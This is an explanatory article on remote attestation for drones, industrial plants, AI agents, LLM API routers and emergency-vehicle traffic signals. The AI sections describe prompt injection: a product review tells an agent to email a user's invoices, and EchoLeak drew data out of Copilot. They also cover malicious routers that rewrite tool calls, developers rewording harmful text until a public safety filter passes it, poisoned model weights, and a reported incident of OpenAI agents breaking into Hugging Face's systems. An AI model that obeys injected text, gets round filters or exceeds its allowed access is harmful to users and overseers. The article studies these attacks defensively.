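The timestamps matter because a correct command at the wrong moment can destabilise a drone. In one test, Wang and colleagues simulated jamming three in every four GPS messages. A minor task then finished early at irregular intervals, which made the timing of navigation commands irregular too. The program followed only permitted paths, but the log recorded the uneven timing.

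ARI proves that the software carried out a mission along permitted paths and on time. Developers specify what counts as critical, either in detail or by choosing a ready-made policy. The verifier also needs the expected ranges and timings for that mission. Wang and colleagues note that the log may reveal inconsistencies that suggest an attack on a sensor, but cannot confirm one.

The verifier often receives ARI's log only after the mission, too late for an execution gate. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the checking onto the drone or vehicle, so it can act while the software runs, and leaves the more thorough analysis to the remote verifier. An attacker who alters the movement of an industrial robot arm can spoil products or cause damage, so *TAT* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) goes beyond the software's path and attests the arm's movement, which requires someone to specify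 the correct movement.

### Attesting a property that someone has chosen

Researchers wanted to attest behaviour before any of these systems existed. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that a hash identifies a program but "says nothing about program behavior". The hash also changes with every update. If users can install any combination of ten independent patches, the verifier may have to recognise 2¹⁰ = 1,024 legitimate versions of the same program.

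Their alternative was a trusted virtual machine of the kind that runs Java programs. Such a machine can inspect a program's structure and monitor the program as it runs. A relying party sends the virtual machine a test, and the virtual machine runs it and attests the result. The test might check whether a program can open arbitrary network connections, or whether its current input has some property. The relying party can therefore accept any version of the program that passes, but it still has to write the test and identify the virtual machine by its hash.

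In property-based attestation, which researchers proposed at about the same time, a trusted certifier does more of this work. The certifier examines configurations and lists those with a stated property, such as keeping different users' data apart. A computer then proves that its configuration is on the list, in some designs without revealing which one. The relying party doesn't have to understand the configurations, but it depends on how the certifier defines the property and how well it examines each configuration.

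Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, apply a similar idea to AI agents on shared supercomputers. Their system, AEGIS, monitors which files, tools and network addresses an agent uses, and compares signed records of this activity with a list of constraints. A user can write the constraints, choose a template, or let a language model infer them from the task description. In tests, constraints alone detected 75% of the attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. If an attacker redirects an agent but it stays within its permitted files, tools and data limits, it still complies with the constraints, so the result depends heavily on how well they are written.

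### A false reading of 62 degrees

Designers can extend attestation to cover inputs, paths, timing and chosen properties, but not whether the data are true. A temperature reading illustrates this limit.

Suppose a chemical plant heats a tank of liquid, and the constructor authorises ten more minutes of heating whenever the liquid is below 80 °C. The liquid is at 95 °C, but the probe has slipped out of it and measures the air above, at 62 °C. The sensor signs the 62 °C reading, and EXIA's record matches because the sensor did send that value. Control-flow attestation shows that the program followed a permitted path, data-flow attestation shows that the value was not altered, and ARI shows that everything happened on time.

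The designers now add a test *T*, which passes a reading *t* if

20 ≤ *t* ≤ 120.

The enclave runs *T* on the reading and includes the result in *d*, and the measurement *m* covers the code of *T*. The report now proves that the stated test ran on this reading and that the reading passed, but the heating continues.

A rule that rejects any change of more than 3 degrees a minute would catch a probe that slipped suddenly, but not one that worked loose over an hour. Comparing the reading with a second probe's would help, unless both probes hung from the same bracket. Each added check may catch more faults, and the report then proves that the reading passed one more test.

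The value of passing depends on facts about probes. Suppose 1% of readings are false, and the tests reject 80% of the false readings and none of the true ones. The share of accepted readings that are false is then

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. Without the tests it would be 1%, so they are well worth having. But the figure of 80% comes from what engineers know about how probes fail, and the attestation report contains no evidence for it.

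An enclave could provide some evidence about the tests by running them on 1,000 recorded faults and signing a statement that they caught 800. Someone would still have to choose the recordings, label them correctly, and judge whether the plant's future faults will resemble them. If the probe gives the same sequence of readings in air as it would in cooler liquid, the enclave will produce the same proof in both cases, however much of the program it attests.

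With formal proof, the user has to choose what to prove. The method of Rousseau and colleagues lets a user attach a condition to an enclave and prove that every result it attests meets that condition. In their sensor example, a program writes the number 21 into memory in place of a real sensor reading, and a second enclave doubles it. The computer-checked proof guarantees that the answer is 42, but not that the input came from a real sensor.

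For some decisions, though, a test can fully establish what the data mean, because the data can contain the fact that the rule needs. Examples include the currency check that Moonwell lacked and a spending limit that depends only on the balance in a particular ledger. But the tank's temperature exists outside the data, so the designers need a reason to believe that the reading follows it. Publishing the attested tests at least lets an engineer notice that none of them checks whether the probe is in the liquid.

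## An AI agent that proves its safety filter ran

An engineer at the chemical plant can at least read the tests that the enclave runs, but a person who uses someone else's AI agent usually has less information. The developer may promise that a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's messages and actions, examines every answer, but the user cannot see whether it does. The developer may not want to let users inspect the agent because its instructions are a trade secret. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues published Proof-of-Guardrail, which lets a developer prove that a particular filter ran while keeping the agent private.

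### A public filter around a private agent

The enclave measures a wrapper program that contains the filter and its settings. The wrapper's source code is public, so anyone can work out the expected measurement. The developer loads the agent as a secret input after the wrapper is running in an AWS Nitro Enclave, so the measurement covers the filter but not the agent.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat with people on its owner's behalf. When the enclave starts, the wrapper restricts its network access and launches a local server, which is the agent's only route to a language model. The server applies the filter to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. Each response *r* to a question *x* comes with an attestation report containing Hash(*x*, *r*).

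The demonstration on the messaging service Telegram hashes only the agent's answer and leaves out the user's question, *x*. In the published example, a user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a newly launched token, and the agent advises against it and attaches a report. A dishonest developer could instead ask the agent a harmless question, obtain "Yes, go ahead" with a valid report, and present both to the user as the reply about the savings. Hashing the question and a nonce from the user along with the answer would prevent this.

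### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the report 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time, because of a wrong measurement, an invalid signature or a mismatched hash. Hashes and signatures should give this result, so the tests mainly show that the software uses them correctly. In these tests, the researchers did not try to get unsafe content past an unmodified filter.

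The enclave made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response to the same examples | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Response to the same examples | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. Generating a report added about 98 milliseconds and verifying it took the user 5 milliseconds, delays that a person chatting with the agent would hardly notice.

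The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. Most of the difference arises because a Nitro enclave has to hold the operating system and all the supporting software in memory, which requires a larger machine.

### The unsafe answers that pass

The safety filter was Llama Guard 3, a language model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On examples from ToxicChat, a test set drawn from real conversations with chatbots, it caught 54% of the unsafe items and flagged 11% of the safe ones. The 46% of unsafe items it missed would pass with a valid proof.

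The published rates imply that about 23% of the test items were unsafe before filtering, and that 13% of those that passed were unsafe. If only 1% of a service's answers were unsafe to begin with, the share among those that passed would be

(0.01 × 0.46) / (0.01 × 0.46 + 0.99 × 0.89) ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. In both cases the filter roughly halves the risk. A user who takes the proof to mean that an answer is safe is relying mostly on unsafe answers being rare in the first place.

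The second filter, Loki, extracts the claims in an answer and checks them by searching the web. It caught 81% of the false examples but also rejected 39% of the true ones. Jin and colleagues did not set out to improve either filter. A developer could put a better one in the same wrapper, and only the measurement in the proof would look different.

These error rates come from a fixed set of examples, but a malicious developer can search for harmful messages that the filter misses. The filter has to be public for users to recognise its measurement, so the developer can run a separate copy and reword a harmful message until it passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers this way while presenting valid proofs. They write that the system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". The private agent could also attack the wrapper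 from inside the enclave, for instance by running its own commands, so they suggest that developers load only prompts, not executable code.

One recommendation is that users demand proof that the agent ran a filter the research community considers best practice, since few people can judge a filter themselves. This would stop a developer from attaching a proof to a filter that does almost nothing, but it would also give attackers a well-known target to practise on.

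### Genuine pages with hostile instructions

In the experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each item to OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests to many models, and acted on the verdict it got back. The report can therefore prove that the wrapper asked for a verdict and obeyed it, but not that Llama Guard produced the verdict. Running the model inside the enclave would let the report prove this too, but its 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 16 gigabytes, all the memory the test server had.

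The agent's model and web searches were also outside services. The wrapper can check each service's TLS certificate, but Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust the service. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a trustworthy source is often a good sign that its data are trustworthy.

A site's reputation is a weaker guide when it publishes what strangers write. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a shop's reviews of a kettle and email the summary to a colleague. One review contains an instruction to forward the user's latest invoices to an unfamiliar address. The shop's certificate is valid, the page is the one the shop served, and an attestation report containing the page's hash passes every check. If the agent follows the instruction, the invoices go to whoever wrote the review. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

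A hostile instruction can change what the agent is trying to do, whereas a false temperature makes a fixed rule give the wrong answer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that ordinary software keeps its instructions separate from its data. In an agent, a language model chooses the next action from all the text it has received and cannot reliably distinguish the user's request from an instruction planted in a web page. An enclave can keep the invoices secret from the cloud company while the agent handles them, but it does not stop the agent from emailing them.

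The survey cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot disclose sensitive data without any action by the user. Authenticating the sender would help only if the recipient accepted email from a short list of people who would never write such a message, or whose accounts nobody had taken over.

### Routers that rewrite commands

Enclaves are much more effective against someone who alters a message in transit. LLM API routers, such as OpenRouter, let developers reach several models through one address and pay one bill. The router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens another to the company that runs the model, so it handles every prompt and response in readable form. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites research that found malicious routers in use, some of which could alter an agent's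 tool calls or steal secrets.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes four attacks from that research. A malicious router can rewrite a command before it reaches the agent. When the model tells a coding agent to install a software package, the router can substitute a malicious one with a nearly identical name. It can also act normally until a particular tool or keyword appears, which makes it hard to catch with test requests. Finally, it can copy passwords and keys from the traffic without changing it.

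Their defence, published in June 2026, moves the part of the router that handles messages into a Nitro enclave. They call it AEGIS, though it has no connection with the system of that name for agents on supercomputers. It works as follows:

1. A small program on the user's machine opens an encrypted connection to the enclave and sends a nonce.
2. The enclave returns a report containing the nonce and a hash of its certificate for that connection.
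3. The user's program checks the report and the measurement. Only then does it send the prompt.
4. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to an address on a list inside the measured code, and returns the response unchanged.

The host still chooses which account pays for the request, but it cannot supply an address of its own. The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a user who checked the report after sending the prompt might already have given away a password.

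All four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against this one. Xie and colleagues recorded the traffic crossing the host and found only encrypted data. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 from the enclave, while a typical model call took about a second. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds. All 300 test requests to three commercial services succeeded.

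The design assumes that the model and the company running it can be trusted. One of the three services was OpenRouter, so on that route the protection ended at another router, which users still had to trust. The relay would also deliver, unaltered, an email command that the hostile kettle review had caused the model to produce. It also does not hide the size and timing of encrypted messages, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed text from the sizes of streamed responses.

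### Code that is known but not good

The router's protection depends on the enclave's code forwarding messages unchanged. Xie and colleagues write that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity", so a malicious operator could write a relay that copies passwords, load it into a genuine enclave and publish its correct measurement.

Publishing the source code lets other people look for any code that copies passwords, and a reproducible build lets them check that the source they read matches the measurement in the attestation report. Xie and colleagues also have the operator record each release in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, so the operator cannot secretly give one customer a special version.

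These steps reveal a fault only if somebody examines the code. The relay was therefore kept to 851 lines, or 1,236 by a broader count that gives 10,434 for the nearest open-source alternative. To test whether a user could realistically check it, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults, one at a time, in a cut-down version and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The test was small, and a malicious author would try harder to hide a fault, so Xie and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that such audits catch everything.

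WhatsApp's private AI service shows what a professional audit can add. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the app compares the enclave's measurement with a ledger kept by a third party before it sends any messages. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security review involving 12 weeks of work, found 28 issues, including eight of high severity. One was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness.

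Another flaw let someone inject code through environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. If the measurement does not cover those settings, a host can change what the program does without changing *m*. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives as its first lesson never to trust data outside the measurement. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch. If Meta had launched without the audit, the ledger could have listed the faulty version, and every phone would have accepted it.

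Source code audits also reveal little about the model itself. Forough and colleagues point out that a model with weights poisoned during training will pass attestation and run exactly as the attacker intended. A hash can show that the weights are the approved ones, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way they can read 851 lines of code. People judge a model mainly by testing it, as in the test that gave Llama Guard's 0.54.

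### What a TRACE record contains

Proof-of-Guardrail and the attested router each use their own evidence format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to create a common one. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of the specification from the company OPAQUE. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop TRACE.

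A TRACE record is a signed file about one run of an agent. The project page for TRACE (2026) gives a sample for an agent that processes payments:

| Part of the record | Content of the sample |
|---|---|
| Model | A version of Claude, with a hash of its weights |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, with the enclave's measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, with enforcement switched on |
| Data class | "Confidential" |
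| Tool transcript | A hash of the log of tool calls, of which there were three |
| Build provenance | The system that built the software, and a hash of the result |
| Appraisal | A verifier's approval, and the policy the verifier applied |

An auditor who later receives the rules and the log can confirm that their hashes match those in the record. The auditor still has to read the rules to judge whether they limit payments sensibly, and read the log to check whether the three calls paid the right people.

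Some parts of the record depend on information the hardware cannot supply. For example, data is "confidential" because somebody labeled it that way. Similarly, Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so a customer's enclave could not compute their hash and would have to accept a value from Anthropic.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports OPAQUE's case for the standard. OPAQUE cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and argues that a written policy and a sandbox configuration do not prove which controls stayed in force. A TRACE record could supply some of that proof, but the claim by OPAQUE's chief executive that the standard can "prove what they actually did" is too strong. The project's reference software enforces rules where an agent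 calls its tools, so the log might miss actions the agent took by another route.

The specification is still at version 0.1, and its developers warn that later versions may be incompatible. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which shows interest but doesn't measure how many companies rely on the records.

### A policy tied to the user's request

The policy hash in a TRACE record identifies the rules but does not link them to the process that produced them. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) adds this link with a sandbox in which regulators can observe an AI agent before its release. The sandbox runs in enclaves on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips.

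KNOX divides the work between two models. A planner reads the user's request before any outside text arrives and writes a manifest that lists the expected tool calls in order, the system calls the tools may make, the applicable regulations and the stopping conditions. The enclave then signs a statement that binds the manifest to the request, tool list, regulations and stopping conditions it was derived from, so a verifier can tell that nobody replaced the policy with a looser one.

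A second model, the executor, carries out the plan. A monitor in the enclave serves as the execution gate and allows a tool call only if its hash matches that of the next expected call. For the kettle reviews, the manifest would list one call to fetch the reviews and one to email the colleague. If the hostile review causes the executor to try to send the invoices, the monitor blocks that call because its hash doesn't match, even if KNOX hasn't recognised the review as hostile.

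Every decision goes into a hash chain, as inputs do in EXIA. A single attestation report covers the chain's final value, so a regulator can detect a missing, altered or reordered entry. Attestation and record-keeping added less than 1% to the running time.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three executor models and 40 simulated sets of tools. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that followed it. An exact comparison should do this, and the simulated tools returned placeholder responses, which made the calls easier to predict. In real use, the text of the email would depend on the reviews, so the planner could not predict its hash. A monitor that compared every word would block the email, but if it left the text unchecked, a hostile review could still influence what the email said.

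Compliance with privacy law requires interpretation, so KNOX uses another language model as a judge. In the tests, the judge blocked every unlawful disclosure with two of the executors and 81.8% of them with the third. For the unlawful disclosures that got through, the record would correctly show that the judge had approved them. The judge also blocked between 4% and 10% of the lawful disclosures.

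A tool can also misbehave after the monitor has allowed it to start. In a test of 100 forbidden system calls, the monitor alone prevented 74%, and adding filters in the operating system raised this to 100%. But the attestation report does not directly show that those filters were installed. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fixing it to future work, yet they also say a verifier can confirm that the operating system enforced the policy, which the report does not establish.

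The manifest will also be wrong if the planner misinterprets the request. If the user has two colleagues called Anna and the planner picks the wrong one, the monitor will allow the email, and the signed statement will correctly show that the program derived the manifest from the user's request.

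## A roadside unit that must decide before the vehicle arrives

An email or a bank transfer can usually wait another second for an attestation check, but an ambulance approaching a red light needs the green before it reaches the junction. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies attestation under this kind of deadline. In its scenario, an emergency vehicle requests a green light from a roadside unit, a computer at the junction. The unit grants the request only if its own software has recently passed attestation, since an intruder who had altered that software could give green lights to anyone.

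### A simulated ambulance and real hardware

The vehicle and the junction were simulated, and the driving simulator supplied the distance and speed. The other parts were real, with a small microcontroller as the vehicle's on-board unit and a Linux computer with a TPM as the roadside unit.

The roadside unit had a TPM but no enclave, so the hardware did not shield its software from an intruder. When a program opened a file covered by a policy, Linux hashed the file and added the hash to a log and to a TPM register. Every two seconds Keylime, an open-source verifier, obtained a signed quote and compared the log with a list of approved files.

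Each request followed the same steps:

1. The simulator detected the approaching vehicle and sent out a beacon.
2. The on-board unit replied with its hardware address and a hash of its firmware.
3. The roadside unit looked for both in a table of registered vehicles. It then asked Keylime for the latest verdict on the roadside unit itself, and for the time of the evidence behind it.
4. The roadside unit made its decision, and if it approved the request, the simulator turned the light green.

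The check on the vehicle is weak because anyone can copy a hardware address, and hostile firmware can send the approved hash in place of its own. Nikou and colleagues exclude such vehicles from the study, so a roadside unit that passed every attestation could still give an impostor a green light.

### Two margins and four outcomes

Suppose the vehicle makes its request at time *t*ᵣ, when it is *d* metres from the junction and travelling at *v* metres a second. It will arrive after

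*D* = *d* / *v*

seconds, which is the time available for a decision. If the roadside unit decides at time *t*_d, the response margin is the time left over:

*M*_R = *D* − (*t*_d − *t*ᵣ).

The attestation evidence dates from an earlier time, *t*ₐ. If *F*_max is the greatest age the operator will accept, the freshness margin is

*M*_F = *F*_max − (*t*_d − *t*ₐ).

An ambulance 100 metres away at 80 km/h arrives in 4.5 seconds. If the decision takes 0.4 seconds, the response margin is 4.1 seconds. Evidence that was 1.5 seconds old when the request came in is 1.9 seconds old at the decision. With an *F*_max of 4.5 seconds, the freshness margin is 2.6 seconds.

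Instead of a plain yes or no, the decision has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Permit | Attestation passed and neither margin is negative |
| Deny: integrity | Attestation failed, or the vehicle is not registered |
| Deny: stale | Attestation passed, but *M*_F is negative |
| Deny: late | Attestation passed and *M*_F is not negative, but *M*_R is |

The operator can use the reason for a refusal to decide what to fix. An integrity failure calls for an investigation, stale evidence for more frequent attestation, and a late decision for a faster network. A gate that checked only the latest verdict would approve a request backed by stale evidence, because that verdict would still be "passed".

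Nikou and colleagues produced the first two outcomes on the hardware. The roadside unit refused an unregistered on-board unit, and Keylime detected a modified file at its next measurement. They worked out the stale cases by calculation, and no late cases occurred.

### Late decisions reported as stale

The order of the checks can hide a late decision. Suppose the ambulance is two seconds away, *F*_max is also two seconds, and congestion delays the decision by three seconds. Any evidence that existed before the request is then at least three seconds old, so the outcome is "stale", even though the decision also came too late.

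This happens whenever *F*_max does not exceed *D* and the evidence predates the request. A late decision is one for which *t*_d − *t*ᵣ is greater than *D*, and *t*ₐ is no later than *t*ᵣ, so

*t*_d − *t*ₐ ≥ *t*_d − *t*ᵣ > *D* ≥ *F*_max.

The freshness margin is therefore negative too, and because the unit checks freshness first, it reports that failure. An engineer reading the log might respond by attesting more often, even though the fault was in the network. If *F*_max were five seconds, evidence one second old at the request would be four seconds old at the decision, and the outcome would be "late". A simpler remedy is to log both margins for every decision, whatever the outcome.

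### How far away the request must come

Nikou and colleagues set *F*_max equal to *D*, so the roadside unit never relies on evidence older than the time the vehicle needs to arrive. Under this policy, any decision that passes the freshness check is also on time.

Let *T* be the interval between attestations, and let *φ* be the fraction of that interval that has passed when the request comes in. The evidence is then *φT* seconds old. If the decision takes *L* seconds, the request succeeds when

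*φT* + *L* ≤ *d* / *v*.

The delay *L* varies, so Nikou and colleagues use *Q*, the value that 95% of the measured delays did not exceed, which was 0.559 seconds. The minimum distance is then

*d*_min = *v*(*Q* + *φT*).

At 110 km/h, or 30.56 metres a second, evidence two seconds old requires a distance of 30.56 × 2.559 = 78.2 metres.

| Age of evidence at the request | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 110 km/h |
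|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 s | 7.8 m | 12.4 m | 17.1 m |
| 1 s | 21.7 m | 34.6 m | 47.6 m |
| 2 s | 35.5 m | 56.9 m | 78.2 m |
| 10 s | 146.7 m | 234.6 m | 322.6 m |

Nikou and colleagues also applied the rule to 60 combinations of four distances from 20 to 150 metres, these three speeds, and five points in the attestation interval. A combination was feasible if at least 95% of the measured delays would have allowed a green light. With an attestation interval of half a second, 54 combinations were feasible, compared with 46 at two seconds and 24 at ten seconds. A simulation that ignored attestation would have counted all 60 as feasible.

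Slower decisions had a similar effect. At the two-second interval, making every decision take five times as long reduced the number of feasible combinations from 46 to 27. An operator can change the attestation interval in a configuration file, while the decision delay depends on the hardware and the network.

The counts depend on which distances and speeds go into the grid, so a single case is easier to interpret. A vehicle 50 metres away at 110 km/h arrives in 1.64 seconds. The average decision took 0.42 seconds, so the evidence can be up to about 1.21 seconds old at the time of the request. If requests arrive at random points in a two-second interval, about 61% succeed (1.21 / 2). The roadside unit refuses the other 39%, although nothing is wrong with the unit or the vehicle. With a ten-second interval, only 12% succeed.

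Ten seconds is an upper limit rather than the usual setting. Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* describes a mode in which the attested machine contacts the verifier, with a default interval of two seconds and a timeout of ten. The verifier in the roadside study also tolerated a gap of ten seconds. Evidence that old would therefore mean that something had delayed the quotes, which an intruder might do deliberately.

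The policy on *F*_max caused all the refusals in these calculations. The slowest of the measured decisions took 0.624 seconds, and the shortest time available in the grid was 0.655, so no decision was late. With a fixed *F*_max of five seconds and an attestation every two seconds, all 60 combinations would have been feasible. Nikou and colleagues call their policy conservative and accept fixed limits as an alternative. A fixed limit seems easier to justify, because the danger of old evidence depends on how quickly somebody could take over the roadside unit, not on the ambulance's speed. But the operator would have to estimate how quickly a takeover could happen, and the study doesn't provide an estimate.

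### Fifty measurements

All the distances in the table depend on 50 measured delays, and *Q* depends mainly on the slowest two or three. Nikou and colleagues give no worst-case bound, so a decision could take longer. Even 50 successes out of 50 would not establish a 95% success rate with much confidence, because a system with exactly that rate would succeed in all 50 trials about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

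They also calculated the age of the evidence instead of measuring it, because Keylime reports times only to the nearest second. The simulated vehicle moved at constant speed, and the unit served one vehicle at a time. They assumed the simulator's distance and speed were correct. A real unit would have to get these from sensors or the vehicle's own report, and a false value from either would give it the wrong *D*.

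The time available is also overstated, because a real signal controller has to stop the cross traffic before it can show green to the ambulance. If that took five seconds, a vehicle at 110 km/h would have to make its request 153 metres earlier, which would be 231 metres away if its evidence were two seconds old.

Congestion could use up more of the time. When Nikou and colleagues flooded the network with about 17,000 messages a second, the average decision took 0.539 seconds, 27% longer than before. The slowest took 0.656 seconds, just over the shortest time available in the grid. These results come from only seven trials on an ordinary network, so they show that congestion slows decisions, but not how much it would slow them over a vehicle radio link. The median time to look up the attestation verdict was only 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.42 for the whole decision, so a faster lookup would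 help little.

An attacker who could not forge anything might still delay an ambulance by flooding the network so that its request arrives late. The roadside unit would refuse the request and leave the signal unchanged. That avoids an unauthorised green light, but it denies the ambulance the service the system exists to provide.

### A verdict that the host can ignore

For the execution gate, which computer runs the software matters more than any of these distances. The roadside unit ran the Keylime verifier, the software that collected the evidence and the program that decided on green lights.

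Suppose an intruder takes full control of that computer and modifies a file covered by the policy. The TPM still signs an accurate quote, and the log contains the hash of the modified file. But the intruder also controls the verifier and can change its verdict to "passed". The intruder could just as easily leave the verdict unchanged and make the decision program approve every request. No choice of *T* or *F*_max prevents either attack.

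Nikou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit their claim accordingly. The test with the modified file shows that the system detects such a change as long as nobody has tampered with the decision process, but not that it can stop a compromised roadside unit from granting green lights.

Keylime's developers did not intend the verifier to run on the machine it checks if an attacker might control that machine. Keylime's *Attestation Security* assumes that an attacker may control the attested machine's files and memory but cannot take over the verifier, and its example puts the verifier elsewhere. A guide from the Linux company SUSE (2025) also tells users to install the verifier on a remote host. Birkholz and colleagues warn designers who combine roles on one machine to check that each role is still secure without the separation.

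Nikou and colleagues propose two fixes. The first is to move the verifier to another computer. The intruder could then no longer change the verdict, and the verifier could alert the operator. But if the signal obeys every command from the roadside unit, the intruder can ignore the alert and turn the light green anyway.

The other repair is to have the signal controller, which switches the lamps, obtain the verdict independently. It would reject a command from the roadside unit if the verdict was bad or missing, so an intruder could not get a green light by suppressing the verdict. The controller would then be an execution gate outside the machine being attested. Because the intruder could falsify a verdict from a verifier on the roadside unit, the controller has to get the verdict from a verifier elsewhere or check the TPM's quotes itself. Nikou and colleagues present the repairs as alternatives,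 but a controller that relies on Keylime needs both.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer that works on the same principle. It runs in protected hardware and restarts the computer unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. Malware therefore cannot prevent a restart by blocking those results, because blocking them triggers one.

With an independent gate, *F*_max also limits how long an intruder can misuse the roadside unit, provided that new evidence would reveal the intrusion. An intruder who takes over the unit just after a successful attestation can obtain green lights until the verifier reports the change. If the intruder blocks further quotes, the last good verdict remains usable until its evidence is *F*_max seconds old, so a limit of five seconds allows up to five seconds of misuse. The operator has to weigh this risk against the genuine requests that would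 be refused under a stricter limit.

The independent check also takes time, and at 110 km/h each tenth of a second adds about three metres to the minimum distance. If the connection to the verifier fails, ambulances lose their priority at that junction until somebody repairs the connection.

### A new quote for each request

The roadside unit attested every two seconds, whether or not a vehicle was coming. With on-demand attestation, the gate sends a nonce when it receives a request, then waits for a new quote containing that nonce. The evidence is then produced after the request, so a late decision need not rely on stale evidence, whatever the value of *F*_max.

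On-demand attestation replaces the age of the evidence with the time needed to produce and check a quote. If that takes *g* seconds, the minimum distance under the policy of Nikou and colleagues is approximately

*d*_min = *v*(*Q* + *g*).

If *g* were half a second, a vehicle at 110 km/h would need 32.4 metres, compared with 78.2 metres for evidence two seconds old. The half second is only an illustration, since Nikou and colleagues did not measure *g*. Their 0.02 seconds was the time to look up an existing verdict. On-demand attestation would also let anyone who can submit requests keep the TPM busy producing quotes.

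It can also miss an intruder who enters and leaves between requests. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, 2017) proposes that unattended devices measure themselves on a schedule and keep the results for a verifier. Scheduled checks leave gaps too. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) estimates that, in a simple example, closing them completely would take almost 80% of a device's processor time, and concludes that this is impractical.

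The TPM's log can reveal some attacks that occur between quotes. Software can add entries to the register but cannot remove them without a restart, so if an intruder runs a modified program and deletes it before the next quote, the program's hash remains in the log. An attack that changes only memory, such as the oversized notice that raised the transfer limit, leaves no entry. According to Keylime, the log also does not guarantee the current state of a file.

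A junction could use periodic attestation to detect intrusions between vehicles and also require a new quote before each green light. Even then, the machine's state can change as soon as it has produced its evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe the aim as making the evidence recent enough for its purpose, since no method eliminates this race condition.

A nonce helps only if the verifier checks that the quote contains it. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, skipped this check for one type of TPM evidence. Veraison issued a new nonce for each session and repeated it in its result, which made the result look fresh, but the component that handled this evidence checked only the signature and the measurements. When Sokolov submitted an old quote in a new session, Veraison accepted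 it.

Sokolov read the source code of four other components and found the same omission in the second TPM component, while the three for other kinds of hardware did compare the nonce. Sokolov fixed the fault with one line that extracts the nonce from the quote and a short rule that compares it with the session's. With this fix, Veraison accepted a quote in its original session and rejected an identical copy in a later one. Sokolov used a software TPM, but that does not affect the finding, because the fault was in the verifier. A Veraison maintainer has approved a change that extracts the nonce and tests for replayed quotes, but it does not include Sokolov's comparison rule.

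### One approval for one green light

A recent verdict from an independent verifier establishes that the roadside unit is running approved software, but not which light should turn green, for how long or for whom. In the earlier work on evidence from AI agents, Sokolov notes that even a perfect appraisal of a platform does not establish that anyone authorised a particular action.

Das (2026), in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, proposes tying each approval to one exact action. The document is an Internet-Draft by an independent researcher, not an adopted standard. Das uses a payment as the main example, but the same steps would work at a junction:

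1. The roadside unit writes out a complete command, giving the junction, the approach, the duration of the green light and a transaction number. The command has no effect yet.
2. A validator checks the attestation result and the rules for green lights. If both are satisfied, it signs an approval that contains a hash of the command, the identity of the signal controller, an expiry time and a nonce.
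3. The controller computes the hash again from the command it has received. It checks that the two hashes match, the signature is valid, the approval has not expired and nobody has used the nonce before.
4. The controller marks the nonce as used and changes the light in a single step.

A command for a different approach would have a different hash, and the controller would reject a reused approval. Das specifies similar tests for a payment, including one that changes the amount from $100 to $100,000. As of September 2026, Das had published no working code or measured delays.

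The hash has to cover every detail that matters. If it leaves out the duration, an intruder can turn an approved 20 seconds of green into 20 minutes. As with the bank's payment gate, the check works only if no other route, such as a maintenance connection, reaches the lamps. The validator also needs to run outside the roadside unit, or the intruder could use it to sign false approvals.

To save time, Das allows the validator to reuse a stored attestation result. The validator must therefore apply *F*_max to the quote behind that result, and the controller must enforce the approval's expiry time.

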